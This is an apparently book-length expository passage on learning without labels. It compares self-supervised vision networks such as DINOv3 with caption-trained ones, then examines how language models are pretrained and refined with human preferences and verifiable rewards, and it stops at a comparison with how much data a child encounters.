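Hinton also worked on SimCLRv2, which the researchers pretrained on all the photographs without labels, then fine-tuned with labels for only 1 or 10 percent of them. One percent is 12,811 labels, or about 13 per category. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2021) gives the corresponding results for a ResNet-50 trained only on the labelled photographs.

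| Share of labels | Labels only, 24 million weights | SimCLRv2, 24 million weights | SimCLRv2, 795 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.4% | 57.9% | 74.9% |
| 10% | 56.4% | 68.4% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 83.1% |

Going from 1 percent of the labels to all of them raised accuracy by 51 points for a network without pretraining, 18 points for a pretrained network of the same size, and only 8 points for the large pretrained network. At ten bits each, the 12,811 labels in the 1 percent sample contain about 128,000 bits, or one bit for every 6,200 weights in the large network. With those labels, the large network came within two points of a ResNet-50 trained with all the labels.

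In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton predicted that label-free pretraining would help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. In the bottom row, where all of ImageNet's labels were used, pretraining did not improve the small network's accuracy, but it raised the large network's from 80.5 to 83.1 percent. Their prediction was therefore right for networks that are large relative to the number of labels.

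Chen and his co-authors improved accuracy further by using the unlabelled photographs a second time. The fine-tuned network predicted the category of every photograph, and they trained a new network of the same design on these predictions. With 1 percent of the labels, this raised accuracy from 74.9 to 76.6 percent. With 10 percent, it reached 80.9 percent, slightly more than the same design trained on all the real labels. Most of the benefit came from having predictions for many photographs. In a test with 1 percent of the labels and a ResNet-50 as the new network, accuracy was 23.6 percent with predictions for only the labelled photographs and 69.0 percent with predictions for all of them.

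These results support Hinton's view that most of the learning can happen before any labels are used. But the labels did more than supply names, since fine-tuning changed the whole network and accuracy kept rising well past a dozen labelled examples per category. This is unsurprising for categories such as ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, whose boundaries are partly set by convention.

Nearest-neighbour classification copies the labels of similar pictures without training a classifier, so it tests more directly whether a network already groups pictures by category. Oquab and colleagues found that DINOv2 scored 83.5 percent this way, only three points below its score with a linear classifier. A masked autoencoder scored 49.4 percent, against 76.6 percent with a linear classifier. Both networks had learned without labels, but only DINOv2 had grouped the photographs roughly as ImageNet's categories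 do.

### Networks that learn from captions

DINOv3's main rivals learn from captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations.

DINOv2 matched this approach. It scored 86.5 percent on ImageNet, just above the 86.2 and 86.4 percent of two large open versions of CLIP, and Scardecchia concludes that it surpassed open caption-trained networks on most tests. Two newer caption-trained networks, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, scored 89.1 and 89.3 percent, slightly ahead of DINOv3. However, all three scored almost the same on two alternative sets of ImageNet test pictures and labels.

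Such comparisons mix the effect of captions with that of the pictures. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) removed this problem by training both kinds of network on the same two billion images from MetaCLIP, a collection made for caption training. CLIP received the images with their text, and the label-free methods received the images alone. One of the resulting label-free networks, Web-DINO, has seven billion weights, about as many as DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues included it in their own tests:

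| Test | DINOv3 | Web-DINO | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from captions? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ImageNet objects | 88.4% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 89.8% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Outlines in everyday scenes | 55.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Depth error indoors (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Following objects through video | 83.3 | 69.5 | 62.9 | 49.8 |
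| Actions recognisable by appearance | 87.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| Actions that depend on movement | 70.1% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 69.0% |

Web-DINO does about as well as the caption-trained networks at outlines and worse at recognising species. DINOv3 beats it on every row, by 13 points on outlines and almost 16 on species. Neither was trained on captions, so leaving them out cannot explain DINOv3's advantage, which must come from differences such as the choice of photographs and the extra training on local detail.

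Captions still provide a connection to language that pictures alone cannot. CLIP can pick out a photograph that matches a written description without further training. To give DINOv3 this ability, Siméoni and colleagues had to train a text network on captioned pictures while keeping the image network frozen. That order is close to Hinton's account of a child who learns to see first and attaches the words later.

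### Outlines, depth and movement

Outlining objects means assigning every part of a picture to a category such as "road" or "chair". The score in the table is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, then averaged over categories. A score of 100 means a perfect match. In this test and the depth test, the researchers froze each network and trained a single layer on its representations of small patches.

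Caption-trained networks do poorly here. Oquab and colleagues suggest that a caption conveys only part of what is in a picture, so training on captions may not bring out fine detail. The caption "a dog on a beach", for example, does not specify where the dog's ear ends and the sand begins. Caption-trained networks are also weak at matching particular objects. In a search for photographs of the same work of art, DINOv3 scored 55.4 and the caption-trained Perception Encoder scored 10.6.

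DINOv3 also beat two networks that had learned indirectly from outlines drawn by people, scoring 55.9 against their 53.0 and 49.3. Developers had trained both networks to imitate other models, including a segmentation model built on such outlines.

The task itself still requires labels, because the final layer has to learn from labelled examples what counts as a road. The frozen DINOv3 network scored 63.0, matching the best specialised systems, when it was given a more complex trainable part on top and several labelled collections to train it. For drawing boxes around objects it scored 66.1, just above the previous best of 66.0. Its competitors had adjusted at least 300 million weights for this task, while DINOv3 used 100 million newly trained weights and kept the original network unchanged.

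Label-free methods have different strengths on video. DINOv3 learned only from still images, yet it can follow an object through a film when given the object's outline in the first frame, by finding patches with similar representations in later frames. It also recognises actions well when a single frame is enough to identify them, as when a pool shows that someone is swimming. On such actions it scores 87.8 percent, against 83.3 for V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues trained on video. V-JEPA 2 is better at recognising actions that depend on movement, scoring 73.8 percent against DINOv3's 70.1.

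Robotics has no equally simple comparison, because a robot's success depends on its planning and hardware as well as its vision. Robot arms using V-JEPA 2 could handle objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data. This shows that label-free video training can support useful action, but not how a label-trained network would have done in its place. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) keeps the training design of V-JEPA 2.1 but adds a separate stream of depth video, so that the robot does not have to work out distances from colour images alone. The depth measurements come from the sensor, so they need no labels either.

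### Where labels are scarce

Ultrasound scans are hard to label, because outlining a tumour takes an expert and experts often disagree. For *USF-MAE*, Megahed, Ducharme and colleagues (2025) collected about 370,000 ultrasound images from 46 public datasets and trained a masked autoencoder on them without labels. They then fine-tuned it with labels for three diagnostic tasks. Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases and raises few false alarms, was 81.6 percent for breast cancer, 79.6 percent for types of ovarian tumour and 82.4 percent for a kind of tumour in the digestive tract.

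The most informative comparison is with UltraSam, an ultrasound network trained on about 280,000 images with outlines marked on them. The label-free network came close to UltraSam on breast cancer and beat it on the other two tasks. This favours label-free training, but UltraSam's labels were for outlining structures, while all three tests involved classifying them. Labels made for one medical task may be much less useful for another, which is a reason to learn general features without them.

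General-purpose networks trained without labels can also help in medicine. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) compared ways of recognising the stages of an eye operation from video. The two larger versions of DINOv3 beat I3D, a label-trained video network common in this field, in all five rounds of testing. The smallest version performed about as well as I3D. V-JEPA 2 did worse than expected for a network trained on video, perhaps because its training videos look so different from surgery.

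Plant science has the same shortage of labels. For *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer*, Guo, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had more than 160,000 very large photographs of plants, but outlines for only 55. They cut the photographs into ten million tiles and trained a masked autoencoder on them, then compared it with one trained on ImageNet, also without labels. They used the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap.

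Trained on all the outlines, the plant network scored 0.869 and the ImageNet network 0.799. With a tenth of the outlines, equivalent to about four photographs, they scored 0.749 and 0.599. Unlabelled pictures from the right field therefore helped more when there were fewer labels. The test set contained only about 11 photographs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### The human choices in unlabelled pictures

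Lao objects that results like these come from training without labels, which is different from training without human supervision. People influence the training at several points before it begins.

People taking photographs usually put the main object in the middle, at a convenient distance and from a familiar side. When Lao searched Google Images for cups, many of the handles pointed to the right. A method that treats two crops of a photograph as showing the same thing depends on this habit of framing a main object, because it works badly if one crop shows a cup and the other a window.

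The designer next chooses which photographs to keep, and then which changes the network should ignore. Flipping a photograph from left to right is harmless for a cat, but it can change the meaning of a road sign. The ultrasound researchers made many such decisions. They removed arrows, text and lesion outlines that doctors had left on the scans, took three frames a second from videos, and hid 25 percent of each image, compared with 75 percent in the original masked autoencoder.

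Lao thinks researchers have stopped noticing these choices. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, the share of papers with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4 percent in 2021 to about 1 percent in 2025. The word may have gone out of fashion, so he also used a language model to scan the full text of 17,435 CVPR papers. By this measure, the share of unsupervised and self-supervised work rose from 10 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2021, then fell to 13 percent in 2025.

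These counts do not show that interest in learning without labels has declined. Lao suggests that it may have become so normal that authors no longer mention it. Better evidence for his argument comes from his check, by hand, of all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title. He found that more and more of them relied on a network that someone else had already trained, and CLIP was among the most common. A method that starts from CLIP uses millions of human captions, even if its paper has "unsupervised" in the title.

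### How the DINO photographs were chosen

DINOv2's developers collected images from web pages and discarded unsafe ones and exact copies, which left 1.2 billion. They then selected images similar to those in existing collections, including ImageNet, a set of landmarks and several sets of images from closely related categories. For each picture in a large collection, a network typically found the four most similar web images. For small collections, the developers sampled from the group of web images that each picture resembled. The resulting dataset had 142 million images.

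No one looked at the web images or read their captions during this selection. But the network that measured similarity had been trained, without labels, on a larger version of ImageNet. The workers who checked ImageNet's labels therefore influenced DINOv2 through both the example images and this network.

Their influence continues in DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used DINOv2 to sort them into clusters. They drew 1.69 billion images from the clusters in a balanced way, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They then added images similar to those in chosen collections, as DINOv2's developers had done, and several public collections in their original form. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each. A tenth of those steps used only ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, so each photograph appeared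 about 320 times.

They measured the value of this selection in shorter training runs. Training on unselected Instagram images gave 84.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and training on the final mixture gave 87.2 percent. Accuracy at recognising plant and animal species rose much more, from 70.1 to 87.0 percent, presumably because rare species appear on Instagram much less often than people and food.

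Balancing the clusters raised the species score to 81.3 percent without using a list of desired subjects. Searching for images similar to those in chosen collections raised it to 86.0 percent and also improved ImageNet accuracy more. Much of the benefit therefore came from variety, which a program can provide, and the rest came from resemblance to pictures that people had already picked out.

Nobody frames satellite images around an object, so they allow a test free of photographers' influence. *Less Is More* (2026) automatically selected satellite images for variety, both between images and within each one. On one archive, pretraining on the selected 1 percent gave better representations than pretraining on everything. More unlabelled data can therefore give worse results than less, even when nobody composed the images.

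A network that does well with less data doesn't necessarily have a better training method. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes LingBot-Vision, which learned from 161 million images, most of them selected from two billion using DINOv2. It matches or beats networks trained on the DINOv2 and DINOv3 collections at tasks such as outlining. Its developers attribute this to their training objective, since DINOv3's collection is ten times larger. But the smaller collection may be better training data. The same could be true of JEM, which beat DINOv3 on such tasks with a twelfth of the data. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require training different methods on the same images.

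### Do the methods fail on ordinary scenes?

In Lao's figure, the DINO family's accuracy on ImageNet rises as developers add photographs centred on objects, but falls when they add more general images. He concludes that the training objective no longer suits the data, because it rewards the model for representing crops of a picture similarly even when they show different things.

The figure cannot isolate the effect of the training images, because it combines networks from the original DINO and from DINOv2, which also differ in size and training method. Oquab and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using one network design and the same number of training steps for every collection. Networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million images, scored 85.9 percent on the usual ImageNet test. Those trained on a random sample of 142 million web images scored 83.3 percent, and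 those trained on the 142 million selected images scored 85.8 percent.

So the drop occurs even when other factors are equal, but the test does not support Lao's explanation. Training on the random images gave the best score for outlining everyday scenes, 48.5, compared with 47.7 for the selected images and 46.6 for ImageNet. If general pictures had made the objective useless, this score should have fallen too. A simpler explanation is that networks do best on the kind of picture they have seen most, so training on photographs of single objects helps on ImageNet's test, while training on photographs of scenes helps with outlining scenes.

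Masked autoencoders provide another check, because they do not require two crops to agree. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) trained one, Pixio, on different collections for the same number of samples. Two billion unselected web images gave worse results than the larger version of ImageNet, but a simple procedure for selecting among them improved the results greatly. The developers blamed the many product shots and pictures of text on the web. Because selection helped even without the assumption that Lao criticises, the results suggest that a lack of variety is at least part of the problem.

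### Are assumptions cheaper than labels?

The obvious reply to Lao is that nothing can learn without assumptions. Somebody has to choose the camera, the pictures and the objective, and supervised learning requires these choices as well as labels. Lao accepts this and does not want researchers to give up useful assumptions. He also points out that some assumptions come from the world rather than from human taste. For example, a rigid object keeps its shape as the camera moves around it.

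The stronger argument for label-free training is that it needs much less human work. A designer decides once that a cat is still a cat when its colours change, and a program applies that decision to a billion photographs. DINOv2's developers removed near-duplicates and selected their 142 million images in less than two days on 160 graphics processors, whereas ImageNet's creators had expected their checking to take 19 years of nonstop work. Even with unselected Instagram images, a later network reached 84.8 percent on ImageNet, more than any of the 2020 networks trained with or without labels, although it was also much larger.

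But anyone who makes this defence can no longer claim that such networks learn from raw data alone. They learn from pictures that people thought worth taking and posting, and the best networks learn from a selection shaped by earlier labelling projects. The savings also depend on knowing which choices suit the field. A laboratory with a new kind of microscope has no equivalent of ImageNet as a guide to good pictures, and may not know which changes in an image are unimportant.

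Lao himself proposes only that authors state which trained networks they used, how they selected their pictures, which changes they taught the network to ignore, and whether they tuned the method on the test data. This would take almost no effort, and it would let readers distinguish between what a method can learn by itself and what people had already put into its pictures.

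## Has predicting the next word solved the problem for language?

Language models depend on people even more than label-free vision networks do, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. But nobody has to annotate that text, and learning without labels has had its greatest success in language.

### One prediction after another

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The network reads the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Exponentials turn these scores into probabilities, as they do for the candidates in SimCLR. The loss depends on p, the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

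loss = −log₂ p

The loss is one bit if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.5, two bits if it gave 0.25, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the text.

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 and "sofa" 0.40, and the next word is "mat". The gradient pushes the score of "mat" up in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the score of "sofa" down in proportion to 0.40. Each push is proportional to the difference between the outcome, which is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for any other, and the probability the network gave that word. The Boltzmann machine's learning rule has the same form, but the machine had to run freely for a long time to estimate its expected values. A language model can calculate them exactly, because it only has to add up one exponential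 for each token in the vocabulary.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the tokens' negative log probabilities add up to the passage's negative log probability. A next-word predictor is therefore a generative model of text. To produce new text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

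A model needs grammar to lower its loss, because "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". It needs facts to continue "The capital of Hungary is". If a story mentions that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, predicting the name of the youngest takes a small inference. A model that assigns equal probability to the three names has a loss of 1.6 bits on that prediction, while one that infers the answer has a loss of almost zero.

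Hinton told Mitchell that his 1986 family-tree network was a "tiny language model", because it predicted the last item of each statement from the first two. For statements about uncles, it learned that the answer had to be one generation older than the person named. Today's models work on the same principle but have many more layers, which can use context to work out the meaning of an ambiguous word.

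### How pretraining came back

Bengio later applied the same kind of network to real text. Hinton told Ford that it was "pretty good" at predicting the next word and learned useful representations of words in the process. Even so, few people expected this to lead very far. After the ImageNet result of 2012, the big technology companies saw that neural networks would work for perception in general, but did not foresee that they would work for language. "And nor really did we," Hinton told Mitchell, although his own first impressive example had been about language. The success of neural networks at machine translation, which was clear to him by about 2015, changed his mind. Those networks learned from texts paired with human translations, so they were not yet learning without labels.

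Label-free pretraining returned in 2018. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next word in thousands of books, and Google's BERT learned to fill in missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned each network with labels for tasks such as answering questions. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, whereas fine-tuning might have needed thousands of labels.

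In an interview with Synced, Hinton described this as a return to the pretraining he had introduced in 2006, brought about by even bigger datasets and networks. He also rejected the interviewer's suggestion that GPT-3 searches for matching text and fills in the rest. He said the model had condensed what it read into its weights and could complete a story in a way that was nothing like the closest match on the web.

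The comeback vindicates Hinton's strategy of learning the structure of the data first and using labels later, but not the methods he had developed for doing so. GPT-3 has no Boltzmann machines, and its layers were trained together rather than one at a time, using backpropagation, which he had once thought inferior.

### What people add afterwards

A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with five more questions, like those on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further to give useful answers. They usually begin with demonstrations, which are good answers that people wrote to sample requests. The model learns to predict these answers token by token, with the same loss as before.

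The next step uses preferences. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A more recent method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

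All this takes far less human work than labelling everything a model reads. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from the work of about 40 contractors. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the sizes of several public collections researchers have used since.

| Collection | What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
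| InstructGPT | Requests with a written answer | about 13,000 |
| InstructGPT | Requests with ranked answers | about 33,000 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Comparisons of two answers | 161,000 |
| Summaries | Comparisons of two summaries | 92,900 |
| OpenAssistant | Messages in 35 languages | 161,443 |
| OpenAssistant | Ratings of those messages | 461,292 |

These amounts agree with what Hinton told Mitchell about ChatGPT. He said that "some fraction of a million" examples of human feedback already made a large difference to a model's behaviour, though one might have thought it would take 100 million to make it behave well. He credited OpenAI with realising this before Google did.

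A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons contain at most 161,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model English or chemistry, but it can be enough to change which answers a model tends to give, if the model can already produce good ones.

Preference training can damage what a model has already learned. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that models trained on human rankings got worse at some standard tests. Mixing some pretraining into this stage reduced the decline without making people like the answers less. The overview also notes that the rankings came from a narrow group of people, so the resulting behaviour reflects that group's preferences.

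Models can now supply much of this feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-made preferences at equal cost instead of equal numbers. Machine-made preferences costing $200 to $400 were enough for high win rates. Human preferences matched them on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times larger, and did not match them on summaries at any budget tested. One widely used set of human preferences also did much worse than another, so the quality of human labels varies too. But a model that judges answers well has usually learned from human feedback itself. Relying on such a model gets more use out of earlier human labels and still depends on them.

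### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Many developers add another stage for mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The checker can be a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can also be a compiler, a proof checker or a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on sample inputs. A common version of the training works like this:

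1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, for example 16.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive result more likely and those of solutions with a negative result less likely.

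If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, each one gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Researchers often describe this training as free of human labels. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it can scale up "without human labeling", but in mathematics the reward depends on matching a known solution, which somebody had to find. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Such an answer is a label, because a person has attached it to an example, and it contains about ten bits, the same as an ImageNet class.

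Reinforcement learning, however, uses that label only to check whether the model's own number is right, whereas supervised learning would train the model to output the labelled number. The check provides at most one bit per attempt, and the model has to produce the reasoning itself. Unit tests are similar, since people have usually written them. A proof checker needs no known answer. It applies the rules of logic to a proposed proof, so its result can serve as a reward without a label.

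*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with a trillion weights "without any human-annotated data". The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Early in the training, a program compared the model's answers with reference answers. For harder problems, another language model made the comparison, also using the reference answer. People had therefore still supplied the answers, though not the reasoning, and the judging model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.

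After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model solved 84.2 percent of the problems from AIME 2026 on the first attempt. Tang and colleagues then collected its shortest correct solutions, had it remove redundant parts, and retrained the original pretrained model on these shortened solutions, which raised the score to 88.1 percent. Another round of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5 percent. A related model with about a tenth as many weights, trained by the same procedure, reached only 65.3 percent in the first round. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the pretrained model.

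The best models of mid-2026 did better still. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2 percent, so the contest is now too easy to distinguish the leading systems. On a harder set of Olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 scored 91.4 percent. These scores can't be credited to next-word prediction alone, because the systems went through several stages of training.

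### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

To find out what each stage contributes, researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and let it try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 47 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 1,024. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt from 1 to 50 percent, it greatly improves the model's performance on a problem the model could already solve.

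Yue and colleagues found this pattern with several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one collection of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen that range. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

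When a model gets many attempts at a problem, some of its successes may be luck. Someone who guesses AIME answers at random has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right number at least once in 1,024 guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The original model had reached the right answer to 25 very hard problems in a collection of school mathematics, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was correct throughout. The pattern also appeared in programming, which is hard to pass by guessing.

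Later experiments support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before a short run of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's success rate on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The model's developers called the result decisive, but that is too strong a claim because the test covered only one model and was small, costing about three dollars.

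Opponents point out that a model may be able to do each part of a solution without ever putting the parts together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps can make long chains of them possible. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem about once in three attempts, even though none of the steps is new to it.

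This is hard to test in ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by using an artificial language of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into certain strings. If b can become "dff", then "dff" can contract back to b. They pretrained a small network on random chains of these steps, then gave it long strings and rewarded it for reducing each one to the correct single letter. The network had only 256 tokens for its answer, too few for all the steps in the harder problems.

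Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, then "bae" can go straight to a. Pretraining had never included such shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the format of the answer and the final letter.

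Copying its own successes helped the network much less. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained it only on attempts that had reached the right letter, it improved quickly at first and then stalled. An attempt can reach the right letter despite an invalid step, and this method copied the invalid step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

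Pretraining still determined whether the shortcuts could develop. They appeared early and often if the pretraining chains contained many contractions in a row. When contractions were just as frequent but tended to occur one at a time, reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts. The network needed practice in reducing strings over several steps before it could learn from rewards to do so faster.

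Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, having it simplify logic circuits. They first showed it how to remove one element at a time, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to remove several at once. On four levels of problems that had been too long for the one-at-a-time method, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 with 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that it had never needed during training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

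These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing solutions more frequent. But they are less dramatic than they sound, because the token limit made the problems impossible. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved many of them using a longer procedure. Reinforcement learning gave the models a new, shorter procedure, which is a real ability, but it did not teach them an unfamiliar subject.

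The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems the model could solve when it came straight after pretraining, but not when the model had first studied worked solutions to the same problems. This test stopped at 32 attempts, but Yue and colleagues sometimes saw the original model take the lead only after hundreds. Tang and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts, found that the range of problems their trillion-weight model could solve grew early in training and then levelled off, while success at the first attempt kept rising.

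A model cannot learn through reinforcement learning from a problem it never solves, because all its attempts receive the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets around this by adding a little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can work, and the trained model more consistently beats the original even with 256 attempts. The new information here comes from the teacher. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that when a model has no access to a solution, ordinary demonstrations or rewards should not be expected to supply the ability without further information.

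So pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and the basic steps, and rewards train the model to use them reliably and sometimes to combine them into new procedures. This broadly agrees with Hinton, who told Synced, speaking about brains, that reinforcement learning is "kind of the icing on the cake" because rewards do not have enough structure to teach most of what there is to learn. Rewards matter more for language models than that phrase suggests, because a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who does not already know the answer.

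### Is text raw data?

Language models are the best evidence that learning without labels works on a large scale. A model trained on the single objective of predicting the next word, which requires no annotation, learns grammar, facts and much of what it needs for reasoning. Broad competence therefore does not require labels for everything, although someone in 2012 might have thought it did.

Yann LeCun, who favours learning without labels as strongly as Hinton does, is among those who think this success is weak evidence about learning from the senses. On this view, text is already a human abstraction. Someone who writes "a cow stood in the field" has separated the cow from its surroundings, chosen a category for it and left out the blades of grass. A network that learns from photographs has to do all of this itself. Training a model to predict the next word therefore directs it towards things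 that people found worth mentioning, while training it to predict pixels also rewards it for predicting details such as the blades of grass.

Words are also easier to predict than film frames because a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, including several plausible ones. No network can do this for the next frame of a film, because there are too many possible frames to list. LeCun proposed predicting representations instead of pixels in response to this difficulty. OpenAI's 2020 experiment with next-pixel prediction fell short of the best label-free methods, and the vision networks that have since caught up with labelled training mostly use other objectives.

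Text contains people's reasoning as well as their categories. Tang and colleagues noticed that their model wrote "brain fart" when it found a mistake and "nailed it" when it judged a result to be good, and they suspect it picked up these habits from internet forums. Rewards made its reasoning more successful, but it had first learned from the reasoning that people had written down. Like the people Hinton described to Ford, a model trained on internet text gets most of its knowledge from others who have already worked it out. Much of that text explains the world to a reader, even though nobody has labelled it for the model.

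Text is unlabelled data for learning language, but it is closer to instruction for learning about things in the world, such as cows. An encyclopedia describes the world much as captions do, but without the pictures, and captions count as weak supervision for a vision network.

LeCun's objection is therefore right about the limits of the evidence from language. The success of GPT-3 and its successors does not show that an infant could learn to see by prediction alone, since an infant has no text. Evidence for that has to come from images, video and children themselves. Hinton's own example of learning without language was throwing a basketball through a hoop from 20 feet away. He told Synced that nobody learns this from a description, and that people learn it by watching how the world works and, better still, by acting in it.

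## Can these methods learn from as little data as a child?

Removing the labels has not reduced the amount of data that networks need. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion photographs, and the largest open language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. A child also has few labels, but learns only from what it experiences while growing up. Researchers have therefore begun to train networks without labels on roughly what a child sees and hears.

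### How much does a child take in?

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, and estimate that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The figure of 100 million is a round number on the high side. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to tens of millions by the age of 12. The post also lists how much text several open models were trained on. The figure for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, comes from the website of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on as much text as a child encounters.

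| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child, by about 13 | up to 100 million words |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion tokens |

Surya Ganguli, a physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford, calculates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. But Ganguli (2026) notes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that children experience more than language.

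Yann LeCun has tried to count the rest. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves together carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

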